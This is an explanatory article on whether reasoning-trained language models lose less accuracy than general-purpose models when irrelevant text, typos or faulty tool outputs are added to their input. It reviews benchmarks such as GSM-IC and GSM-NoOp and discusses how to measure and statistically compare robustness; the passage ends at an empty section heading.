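# Does reasoning training make language models more robust to noisy input?

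## What is a reasoning model, and what counts as noise in its input?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made these models well known, and they do much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming. The benchmarks that show these gains mostly contain clean problems, in which every sentence is relevant and every word is spelled correctly. In ordinary use, the input may also contain irrelevant documents from a search tool, typing errors, or an earlier conversation on another subject. Researchers call this input noise, and a model is robust to it to the extent that its answers stay correct when the noise is present. Researchers disagree on whether reasoning training makes models more robust, partly because they use both "reasoning model" and "noise" loosely.

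### From language model to reasoning model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as common words, fragments of rare words and punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Everything the model writes therefore becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

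Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. They then tune it on examples of requests with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. The result is a general-purpose model, which follows instructions and converses but does not reason at length in a separate stage before answering.

Users can still prompt such a model to write out its steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt either shows a few problems with worked solutions or adds a line such as "Let's think step by step". In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write the general scheme as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces a reasoning trace T and an answer A. Noise can occur in x or C, and it can affect the answer directly or through the trace.

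A reasoning model produces T without being asked, as a result of two kinds of training. The first is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a simple program compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes outputs like those that earned a reward more likely. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final answer is right. Some developers have instead used a second model to score each step. The second kind of training is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's outputs, including its reasoning traces. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which appears in several robustness studies, is a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

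Wang and colleagues see no obvious difference in structure between reasoning models and earlier chat models, and note that developers build reasoning models from well-trained chat models. So if a reasoning model handles noise differently, the cause should be its training or the extra text it writes, and an experiment can confuse the two.

The line between the types has also blurred, because many current systems are hybrid models, which a user can run with extended reasoning on or off, or at different levels of effort. DeepSeek's V4 models have a reasoning switch that is on by default and an effort setting of low, high or max, according to the developer guide *Thinking Mode*. In the GPT-6 family, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept an effort of "none", but the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a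 developer can turn off reasoning in Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, whereas Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error if a developer tries to turn it off. Google's Gemini 4 Argon offers low, medium and high effort, with medium as the default, and Gemini 4 models do not support the "minimal" setting, according to Google Cloud's *Thinking*.

On several of the strongest models, a robustness test can therefore only compare less reasoning with more. The settings also don't control reasoning precisely. Google Cloud warns that a model may answer some requests without reasoning even when a level is set, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text in its answer when reasoning is off. According to DeepSeek's guide, V4-Pro ran requests for "low" effort at "high", with a change announced for early August 2026, so a researcher who compared the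 two levels before then would have tested the same setting twice.

Turning off a hybrid model's reasoning doesn't make it a general-purpose model, because its weights still reflect the reasoning training. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off measures the effect of writing a trace. Measuring the effect of the training requires two models that differ in that training and in as little else as possible.

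### Kinds of input noise

Input noise is any change to the input that leaves the task solvable and the correct answer the same. Consider the problem "A café sells tea at 3 dollars a cup. Ana buys 4 cups. How much does she pay?" Each change below leaves the answer at 12 dollars.

| Kind of noise | Example |
|---|---|
| Random irrelevant text | A paragraph on the history of lighthouses stands before the problem |
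| On-topic irrelevant fact | "The café also sells 9 kinds of cake." |
| Hard negative | "At the café across the street, Anna buys 4 cups of tea at 5 dollars a cup." |
| Typing error | "A café selsl tea at 3 dolars a cup." |
| Faulty tool output | A calculator that the model calls returns 3 × 4 = 14 |
| Adversarial padding | A sentence of trivia that an attacker keeps because it made models miscalculate in earlier trials |

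Added passages of the first three kinds are distractors, and they differ mainly in how closely they resemble the material the model needs. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents NoisyBench, a benchmark that covers both ends of that range. Its random text consists of unrelated documents, or unrelated chat histories from a collection of real conversations. For hard negatives, the researchers had a language model write a misleading passage for each benchmark question. They then filtered out cases in which the added text might help with the task, which removed 2.7% of the data and left 2,766 examples per condition. Without this filter, a model could look robust when it had merely used a hint in the added text.

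Typing errors alter the question's own words rather than adding competing content. A misspelled word usually splits into different tokens than the correct word, so the model starts from a damaged reading of the question. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests keyboard slips and swapped letters.

Adversarial padding differs from random text in how it is selected. The same sentence about lighthouses is random text if a researcher drew it at random, and adversarial padding if an attacker tried a thousand sentences and kept the one that did the most harm. The average damage from random text is therefore a poor guide to the worst case from adversarial padding. Work on the worst case predates today's large language models. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that sentences written to distract could mislead the question-answering systems of the day.

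A typing error that turns 3 dollars into 8 dollars is not noise, because it changes the answer. A faulty calculator result counts as noise only if the model can get the right figure another way, as it can with 3 × 4. If the tool is the only source of a figure, such as today's exchange rate, a wrong output makes the task unsolvable.

Missing and contradictory premises are a separate problem from noise, because the model has to notice that something is wrong with the task, whereas under noise it has to carry on with a task that is sound. Without the price of the tea, for example, the correct response is that the question has no answer. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which reasoning models had more trouble than other models in recognising unanswerable questions and declining them. A model could have this weakness and still be very good at ignoring irrelevant text, or the reverse.

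### The origin of the question: GSM-IC

The experiment that made distraction a standard topic for large language models predates reasoning models. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. One original problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age now. The modified version adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

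The researchers generated the added sentences from templates, varying whether the sentence was on the topic of the problem, whether it mentioned a character from it ("Jeanne's neighbor" in a problem about Jeanne), and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. They checked by hand that the additions were acceptable English and left the answer unchanged. The full set, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems. Most of the tests ran OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on a sample of 4,000, using four ways of prompting for worked solutions. Two of these were least-to-most prompting, which has the model split the problem into smaller questions first, and program prompting, which has it write a short Python program.

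| Prompting method | Clean accuracy (%) | One irrelevant sentence (%) | Same, with instruction to ignore (%) | Base problems solved in every variant, no instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, worked example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 6.0 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 18.0 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 5.0 |
| Chain of thought, no example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 1.0 |

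Adding a single sentence lowered the accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting by 22.6 percentage points. The results in the last column are even worse, partly because the measure is strict. The sample holds about forty variants of each base problem, and a wrong answer on any of them counts as failure. The clean figures are also somewhat inflated, since Shi and colleagues chose only problems that at least one of their methods had already solved. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, and even a harmless rewording might have turned a few into failures.

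Selection cannot explain the differences among the noisy problems, though. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Accuracy also fell when the added sentence shared character names with the problem and, to a lesser extent, when its numbers were similar in size. Much of the harm comes from resemblance to the real problem, which helps explain the later interest in hard negatives.

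The instruction in the fourth column read "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." It recovered about a quarter of the loss for chain-of-thought prompting with a worked example, and less for the other methods. The models could evidently follow it to some degree, but they could not reliably tell which sentence was irrelevant. *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) tested a similar instruction on GSM-IC with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat and found no consistent improvement.

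Two other results from GSM-IC bear more directly on reasoning models. Using extra computation to sample twenty solutions per problem and take the majority answer raised chain-of-thought accuracy under noise from 72.4% to 88.1%. A prompt with four worked examples did better than a prompt with one on ordinary GSM8K problems (66.3% against 60.3%) but slightly worse on noisy problems that needed more than two steps (69.4% against 70.8%). The gap on noisy problems grew to more than five points when both prompts included the instruction to ignore irrelevant information. A change that improves clean accuracy therefore need not improve robustness, and how to compare models that differ in both is a separate question of measurement.

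### Two opposed expectations

None of the models tested in the GSM-IC paper had been through reasoning training. There are plausible arguments that such training should make models more robust to noisy input, and also that it should make them less robust.

Reasoning training might make a model more robust to noise by giving it a chance to check its work. A model that answers at once has no opportunity to check anything, as Anthropic points out in its case for extended reasoning, while a model with a trace can test an approach and abandon it. It could check whether Claire's father has any bearing on Jessica's age, find that he has none, and ignore him. Reasoning models do show more of this kind of behaviour. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a comparison across seven model families and six benchmarks, reports self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from models with reasoning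 training, against 3–15% for their counterparts. Hypothesis testing shows a similar gap, but planning was about equally common in both groups on two of the benchmarks. These figures only measure how often each behaviour occurs, and a model may correct itself often without ever correcting the mistake that a distractor caused.

Weston and Sukhbaatar provide more direct evidence that deliberate filtering can work. In their method, the model first rewrites the input without the irrelevant parts, then answers from the rewritten version alone. On GSM-IC problems with on-topic distractors, this raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-70B-chat from 51.7% to 61.3%. In a related test, where the user's question came with an opinion about the answer, often a wrong one, part of the gain depended on removing the original text. Accuracy was 62.8% without the method, 80.3% with it, and 74.5% when the model could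 still see the original alongside the rewritten version. A reasoning model normally keeps the original input in its context too, even if it writes in its trace that a sentence is irrelevant.

The pessimistic argument is that every step is another chance to go wrong, and that later steps build on earlier ones. GSM-IC already contained cases of this, including a problem in which Maria buys a bar of soap for 8 dollars every two months, her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months, and the question is what Maria spends on soap in a year. The correct answer is 48 dollars. Under least-to-most prompting, the model's first sub-question was how much Maria spends on soap every ten months, and its final answer was 960 dollars. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the model copied the sentence about the neighbour into its solution but did not use the ten in its arithmetic. It multiplied 8 by 12 to get 96.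 Lee and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for models that plan over many steps with tools, where a hypothesis that began with a distractor carries over from one step to the next. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* suggests the same happens with typing errors, where a long trace seems to carry an early misreading forward instead of correcting it.

A toy model shows where the two arguments differ. Let *s* be the probability that a model uses the irrelevant material when it answers immediately, and suppose a reasoning trace begins with the same probability. At each further step, a trace that isn't using the material starts using it with probability *a*, and a trace that is using it stops with probability *b*. Over many steps, the probability that the trace is using the material approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*), whatever *s* was. Long reasoning helps if that limit is below *s* and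 hurts if it is above. If *a* is 2% and *b* is 10%, the limit is about 17%. If *b* is 1% instead, the limit is about 67%. Real traces are less regular, but people on both sides can accept this model and still disagree about the sizes of *a* and *b*.

Reinforcement learning on clean problems could plausibly raise *b*, because a model that catches its own errors gets more answers right and so earns more reward. This training gives the model no practice at keeping *a* low, since clean problems contain nothing to ignore. It is an empirical question whether a model that learns to catch its own arithmetic slips also learns to disregard a sentence that someone else put in the question.

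## How can robustness be compared when models differ in accuracy?

Reasoning models usually have higher clean accuracy than general-purpose models, so when researchers add noise to both, they are comparing drops from different starting points. If model A falls from 90% to 80% and model B from 50% to 42%, it isn't obvious which model the noise damaged more. There are at least four reasonable ways to measure the damage, and they can rank the models differently.

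### Four measures of damage

Write *c* for clean accuracy and *n* for accuracy under noise, both as fractions.

| Measure | Formula | Model A (90% to 80%) | Model B (50% to 42%) | Less damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss (the noise gap) | *c* − *n* | 10 points | 8 points | B |
| Relative loss | (*c* − *n*) / *c* | 11% | 16% | A |
| Ratio of error rates | (1 − *n*) / (1 − *c*) | 2.0 | 1.16 | B |
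| Change in log-odds | ln[*c*/(1 − *c*)] − ln[*n*/(1 − *n*)] | 0.81 | 0.32 | B |

Each measure suits a different practical question. Absolute loss is the number of extra mistakes to expect per hundred tasks. Relative loss is the share of correct answers lost, which matters to someone who pays for every attempt but can only use correct answers. That person's cost per correct answer rises by 12.5% with A and by 19% with B. The ratio of error rates matters to someone who has to fix the errors, which double with A and rise by only 16% with B.

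The change in log-odds is less intuitive. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so A's odds fall from 9 to 4 and B's from 1 to about 0.72. Taking logarithms gives a scale with no upper or lower limit, on which a ten-point fall counts for more near the top than in the middle. A fall from 95% to 85% is a change of 1.21, while a fall from 65% to 55% is a change of 0.42. This measure is useful for judging whether noise shifted two models by a similar amount, given where each began. It also combines two of the other measures, since it equals ln(*c*/*n*) plus the logarithm of the error ratio. For A these parts are 0.12 and 0.69, so most of its change comes from the doubling of its errors.

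A gets 80% of the noisy tasks right and B gets 42%, so most users with noisy input should choose A, regardless of which model is judged more robust.

Relative loss divides by clean accuracy, which favors the more accurate model, while the error ratio divides by the clean error rate, which favors the less accurate one. Since the reasoning model is usually the more accurate of the two, the choice of measure can determine which model appears more robust. Sometimes, though, all four measures agree. If noise hurts both models and the more accurate one has the smaller error ratio, it also does better on the other three measures. In the example, this would require A's accuracy to stay above 88.4%. If the less accurate model has the smaller relative loss, it does better on all four, which would require B's accuracy to stay above 44.4%.

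The epidemiology paper *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must differ across levels of the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. So if two models differ in clean accuracy and noise lowers both by the same number of points, their relative losses differ. The choice of scale doesn't change which model looks more robust when noise hurts one and helps the other, because changing the scale cannot reverse the direction of an effect.

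A metric's name often doesn't make clear whether it measures absolute or relative loss. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "accuracy drop" can be an absolute or a percentage difference, and the "Drop Rate" in *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) is an absolute loss. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced relative loss as the "Performance Drop Rate" because absolute drops may not be comparable when models start from different levels. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that this rate treats gains and losses unequally when it is calculated for each task and then averaged. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a loss of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700%, so a few tasks on which noise happened to help can dominate the average.

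Results from image classifiers give some support for using log-odds. When many classifiers' accuracy on a standard test is plotted against their accuracy on a shifted one, the points lie close to a straight line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that the line fits better on the log-odds scale than on raw accuracy (R² of 0.998 against 0.981 on the CIFAR-10 images). *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses such a trend to define "effective robustness", a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the trend predicts from its clean score. Effective robustness is probably the fairest comparison where it is available, but fitting the line requires results from many models. The line's slope may also differ from one, in which case even the change in log-odds depends on a model's clean accuracy.

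### Tasks that cannot show damage

If a model never solves a task, noise cannot lower its score on that task, so the task adds a zero to the average loss. This floor effect makes weak models look robust on hard benchmarks, and it can be large. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) left out the fifth of model–task pairs that had no correct answers on clean input, and the average loss from an irrelevant passage rose from 12.6 to 17.1 points. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores 30% on clean input has only about five points to lose.

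Ceiling effects hide the damage that noise does to highly accurate models. If noise lowers a model's chance of success from 99.9% to 99%, errors become ten times as common, but a test of 100 tasks will probably show one error or none. A benchmark on which every model scores close to 100% with and without noise is therefore little help in judging which model could tolerate more noise.

Some studies count only tasks that the model solved with clean input, so that low initial accuracy doesn't limit how far the score can fall. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) records a "flip" when a model solves a school arithmetic problem but fails the same problem with different character names or number formats. *AutoEvoEval* (2025) reports the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. For GPT-4, this share was 0.960 with reformatted answer options and 0.733 with irrelevant characters inserted.

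This is a sensible measure of how much of a model's existing ability the noise takes away, but it leaves out tasks that the model gets right only under noise. A count of all changed answers has a different weakness, since it includes changes from one wrong answer to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed their answers on roughly 19.5% of samples under one perturbation, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.

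Selecting tasks that a model solved in the clean run also selects for luck, as with the base problems of GSM-IC. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving any task, with or without noise. It solves about 70 of 100 tasks in the clean run, then fails about 21 of those 70 in the noisy run. A study that counted only those 70 tasks would report that noise caused 30% of them to fail, even though the noise had no effect. Overall accuracy would stay at about 70%, because the model would also solve about 21 of the 30 tasks it failed in the clean run.

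### Answers that change between identical runs

Any measure based on changed answers needs a baseline, the share of answers that change when a researcher runs the same clean input twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable next token, but a study still needs a baseline because results can vary between identical runs. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) shows accuracy on college mathematics questions varying over 20 identical runs at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The amount of variation differs greatly between cases. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models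 ten times each on 150 tasks that required a short output, a correctly formed call to a software tool, and at most 2.7% of the tasks ever switched between pass and fail. In Akimitsu's pilot runs, DeepSeek-R1 changed its final answer on about one item in five, and according to DeepSeek's documentation, the temperature setting has no effect on that model. A reasoning model may therefore need a much larger allowance for chance than the general-purpose model it is compared with, and a study that makes no allowance will overstate the reasoning model's fragility.

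Chen and colleagues also found that outputs the grader couldn't parse made up 30% of failures for Llama 3.1 8B but less than 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model can be marked wrong because it hit its token limit before answering, too, so a noise gap is not always due to bad reasoning.

### Scoring rules that inflate damage

In the strictest figures for GSM-IC, a problem counted as failed if the model failed any noisy version of it. If a model makes an error with probability *e* independently on each attempt, it fails at least one of *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*. With an error rate of 10% and eight attempts, that is 57%. Comparing this with the 10% from a single clean run would show a loss of 47 points even if the noise had no effect. For a model with an error rate of 1%, the same rule gives about 8%, so the less accurate model also looks far more fragile.

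Real errors are not independent, because models tend to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for a given average error rate, and the lower limit is *e* itself. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six datasets and counted a model as consistent on a task only if its answers to all 24 variants agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, and they conclude that robustness mostly follows from mastering a task. Part of that link comes from requiring all 24 answers to agree, since the agreement expected by chance is close to zero for any model below about 80% accuracy. But this requirement can't explain the whole link, because the models were consistent on 81–94% of tasks in a dataset of film reviews, where chance would give 33–54%. Accuracy doesn't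 fully explain consistency either. On a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

Scoring clean and noisy runs by the same rule with the same number of attempts removes the spurious loss, but the choice of rule still affects how large a real loss appears. In NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues score most tasks by pass@k, which counts a success if any of *k* attempts succeeds, and the tool-use tasks by pass^k, which requires all *k* to succeed. Suppose noise cuts the chance of success on each attempt from 90% to 60%. With eight attempts, pass@k stays near 100%, while pass^k falls from 43% to under 2%.

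Lee and colleagues then combine the eleven scores by harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate the result. This happened with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the source of the paper's headline drop of about 80%. Its harmonic mean fell by 80.6%, from 32.4 on clean input to 6.3 with hard negatives. Its score on one task, retail customer service with tools, fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and the 0.8 accounts for over 70% of the sum of reciprocals with hard negatives. Without that task, the harmonic mean would fall by about 51%. The ordinary average of all eleven scores falls by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. With random documents, the model's loss is 64% by harmonic mean and 25% by ordinary average.

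A harmonic mean is defensible if a system is only useful when it can do every task, but it is a poor estimate of how much noise hurts on a typical task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no score near zero, and its loss with hard negatives changes less, from 38% to 29%. A 29% loss is still large, so the finding that hard negatives do serious damage doesn't depend on the averaging method.

### "Reasoning protects" is a claim about an interaction

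A researcher can show that noise hurts a model by comparing its accuracy on clean and noisy input. Testing whether reasoning protects against noise requires measuring this drop in accuracy for two models and subtracting the reasoning model's drop from the general-purpose model's. Statisticians call the result an interaction between noise and model type, and it is much harder to measure than a single drop.

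The statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why a difference in robustness can be hard to detect. In a balanced experiment, the average effect of noise compares two halves of the data, while the interaction, here the difference in noise's effect between the two kinds of model, compares four quarters. This doubles the standard error. Suppose noise lowers the accuracy of general-purpose models by 25 points and of reasoning models by 15. The average effect is 20 points and the interaction is 10. Because the interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, detecting it equally reliably takes sixteen times as much data. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have a 10% chance of detecting this interaction, and the estimates that did reach statistical significance would on average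 be more than three times too large. If general-purpose models instead lost 40 points and reasoning models none, the interaction would be 40 points, and the same amount of data would be enough to detect both effects. A study designed to detect the average effect should therefore detect complete protection from noise but could easily miss partial protection.

Comparing robustness requires testing the difference between the models' losses, but a common mistake is to test each model separately. Suppose a general-purpose model loses 6 points and a reasoning model loses 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first loss is statistically significant, which might suggest that only the general-purpose model is vulnerable. But the difference between the losses is 2 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 if the estimates are independent, so it isn't evidence that reasoning training protects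 the model. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists inferring a difference from separate tests among the reasons why so many undersized studies of interactions appear to succeed.

Researchers can get by with less data if they give both models the same tasks and run each task several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a comparison of two models on the same 198 questions can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Repetition is often worthwhile because randomness in the answers usually adds more uncertainty to such paired comparisons than the choice of questions does, according to Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Miller's figures are for a single difference between two models, but an interaction involves four sets of answers, which doubles the variance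 from that randomness.

Two models differ in many ways besides reasoning training, so a claim about reasoning models in general needs several models of each type. Adding tasks or runs doesn't make up for having too few models. Finding no significant interaction also doesn't show that the two types are equally robust. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

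## Do reasoning models lose less when irrelevant text is added?

Some reasoning models lose much less accuracy than general-purpose models when researchers add irrelevant text to a task, while others lose as much or more. In the largest comparison, which covered 38 models, those that reason by default lost about as many percentage points as those with no reasoning mode. The reasoning models lost a smaller share of their correct answers, but mainly because they had more to begin with. The models also differ in developer, size and age, so these comparisons are more useful for choosing a model than for judging what reasoning training does.

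### GSM-NoOp and the first reasoning models

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, alongside GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and 21 open models. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 versions of each. For the GSM-NoOp variant, they also added a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The general-purpose model Llama3-8B made the same mistake.

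The table compares accuracy with and without the added statement. The four measures of damage are calculated here from the published accuracies.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | With added statement (%) | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss | Ratio of error rates | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 41% | 5.5 | 2.24 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% | 7.2 | 2.39 |
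| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 30% | 6.2 | 2.18 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% | 3.1 | 1.31 |

o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o and did better on all four measures. The general-purpose models wrote out their steps too, because every prompt contained eight worked solutions, so o1-preview's advantage was over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The results for o1-mini are less clear. It lost only 3 points less than GPT-4o, which could be chance, since all the questions come from 100 templates. It lost 9 points less than GPT-4o-mini, but its error rate grew by a slightly larger factor.

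The paper's often-quoted headline figure, a drop of up to 65%, is the result for Phi-3-mini, a small general-purpose model. It matches the model's fall in percentage points, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp.

Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so outsiders cannot check whether the added statements were irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable statements in the style of the published examples. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each could reasonably affect the answer, and classified only 117 (12%) as irrelevant. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. On the 117 questions that passed the check, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically significant.

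This suggests that many of the "errors" on GSM-NoOp were reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may well mean that they shouldn't count. But ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Another GSM-NoOp problem lists current prices for school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, adding that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291, although the wording leaves little doubt about which prices apply. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight worked examples in which the solution ignored an added statement. These should have cleared up any confusion about what the questioner wanted, but Llama3-8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

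The check may also have made the test too easy, because a strong model used to pick out irrelevant statements may reject the ones that strong models have trouble ignoring. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second judge, kept more of the statements (36%), and accuracy on that larger set still didn't fall detectably. Plainly irrelevant statements in school arithmetic therefore probably no longer lower good models' accuracy much, even for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. If so, o1-preview's smaller loss on the original questions may partly come from interpreting ambiguous ones differently.

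*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) criticizes the paper on a separate point. It re-tested the claim that changing names and numbers lowers accuracy, and found a statistically significant change in only 8 of 20 open models. It left out both the irrelevant statements and the o1 models, so it doesn't bear on this question.

### Medical questions and the problem of baseline accuracy

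Two studies of medical exam questions seem to favour reasoning models. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin et al., 2025) had GPT-4o write clinically irrelevant sentences, each using a term from one of the wrong answer options. In a question about a boy with a urinary infection, for example, the patient jokes that a mystery novel has a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". One of the wrong options is a virus with single-stranded DNA, and GPT-4o chose that option, calling the joke a crucial hint.

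Sentences of this kind lowered accuracy by 2 to 18 points, depending on the model. Sentences about the health of relatives, friends or pets had a similar effect. The most robust models were proprietary ones built for reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, proprietary models as a group lost only about 4 points, compared with about 11 for general open models. Models with higher clean accuracy also lost less, and clean accuracy accounted for 58% of the variation in losses with the first kind of sentence and 49% with the second. o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also among the most capable models tested, so their robustness may have come from knowing more medicine.

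The same team found a similar pattern when it tested 28 models on 2,904 neurosurgery questions (Vishwanath, Alyakin et al., 2025, *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models*). Proprietary models lost 1.4–6.7% and general open models lost 5.6–20.4%. Models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose less (rank correlation −0.66). A floor effect can't explain this, because it would make weaker models look more robust. A more likely explanation is that a model that doesn't know the answer relies on whatever clues are in the question, and here the added sentence suggested a wrong option. If so, the same model might be much less vulnerable to a passage that doesn't suggest any particular answer.

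### Thirty-eight models on sixty economics problems

Akimitsu's experiment is a much better test of the difference between model types because it included enough models to compare groups. It used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems on subjects such as monopoly pricing and labour supply. Each problem has one verifiable answer, and solving it means working through several steps of an economic model. Akimitsu added a passage to each problem that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passages had a median length of 37 words, compared with 226 for the problems.

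Akimitsu gave the 38 models each problem with and without the passage, and with and without a request for a complete explanation. Each model answered all four versions five times. Akimitsu excluded the few responses that were cut off or failed, which left 45,402 scored responses. Another model, Grok 4.3, graded most of the answers against the known solutions, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. Truncation would have lowered reasoning models' scores on the hardest problems, so Akimitsu also raised the output limit to 32,000 tokens and, where there was an alternative, avoided hosting companies that cut off long answers.

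Every model ran in its default mode. Seventeen models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason by default. Another sixteen, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, can reason but did not under these settings. Many of these are hybrid models with reasoning off. Only five had no reasoning mode: two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash and three Qwen3 models.

| Type of model | Number | Clean accuracy | With irrelevant passage | Absolute loss (points) |
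|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 0.665 | 0.551 | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but did not | 16 | 0.549 | 0.421 | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 0.443 | 0.304 | 13.9 |

The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy rose by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. The worst-affected model lost 27.3 points. Models that reason by default were among both the most and the least affected, so a model's type is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it will lose.

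Akimitsu found no significant difference in loss between the three types of model (p = 0.67). Models that could reason but didn't use it lost an estimated 1.4 points more than models that reason by default, and models with no reasoning mode lost an estimated 2.6 points more. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors, run from 3.3 points less to 6.1 points more for the first difference and from 3.5 points less to 8.7 points more for the second.

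The result therefore rules out complete protection, since models that reason by default clearly lost accuracy, but it doesn't rule out partial protection. With a standard error of 3 points, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points between the models that reason by default and those with no reasoning mode. If reasoning models had lost a quarter less, the experiment would probably have missed it. The standard error is itself uncertain because it depends on only five models with no reasoning mode, from just two developers. Akimitsu's heading for the result, "Reasoning Ability Confers No Protection", is stronger than the evidence supports, although Akimitsu acknowledges in the text that a null result doesn't show that the types of model are alike.

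Accuracy and robustness were linked in the medical studies but not here. The correlation between a model's clean accuracy and its absolute loss was 0.00, and among the strongest models the loss ranged from 2 to 23 points. One possible reason is that these problems mostly require a derivation, so there is no wrong option for the added text to suggest. Another is the floor effect, which probably hides more of the loss in models with no reasoning mode than in the others.

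### The economics results on other measures

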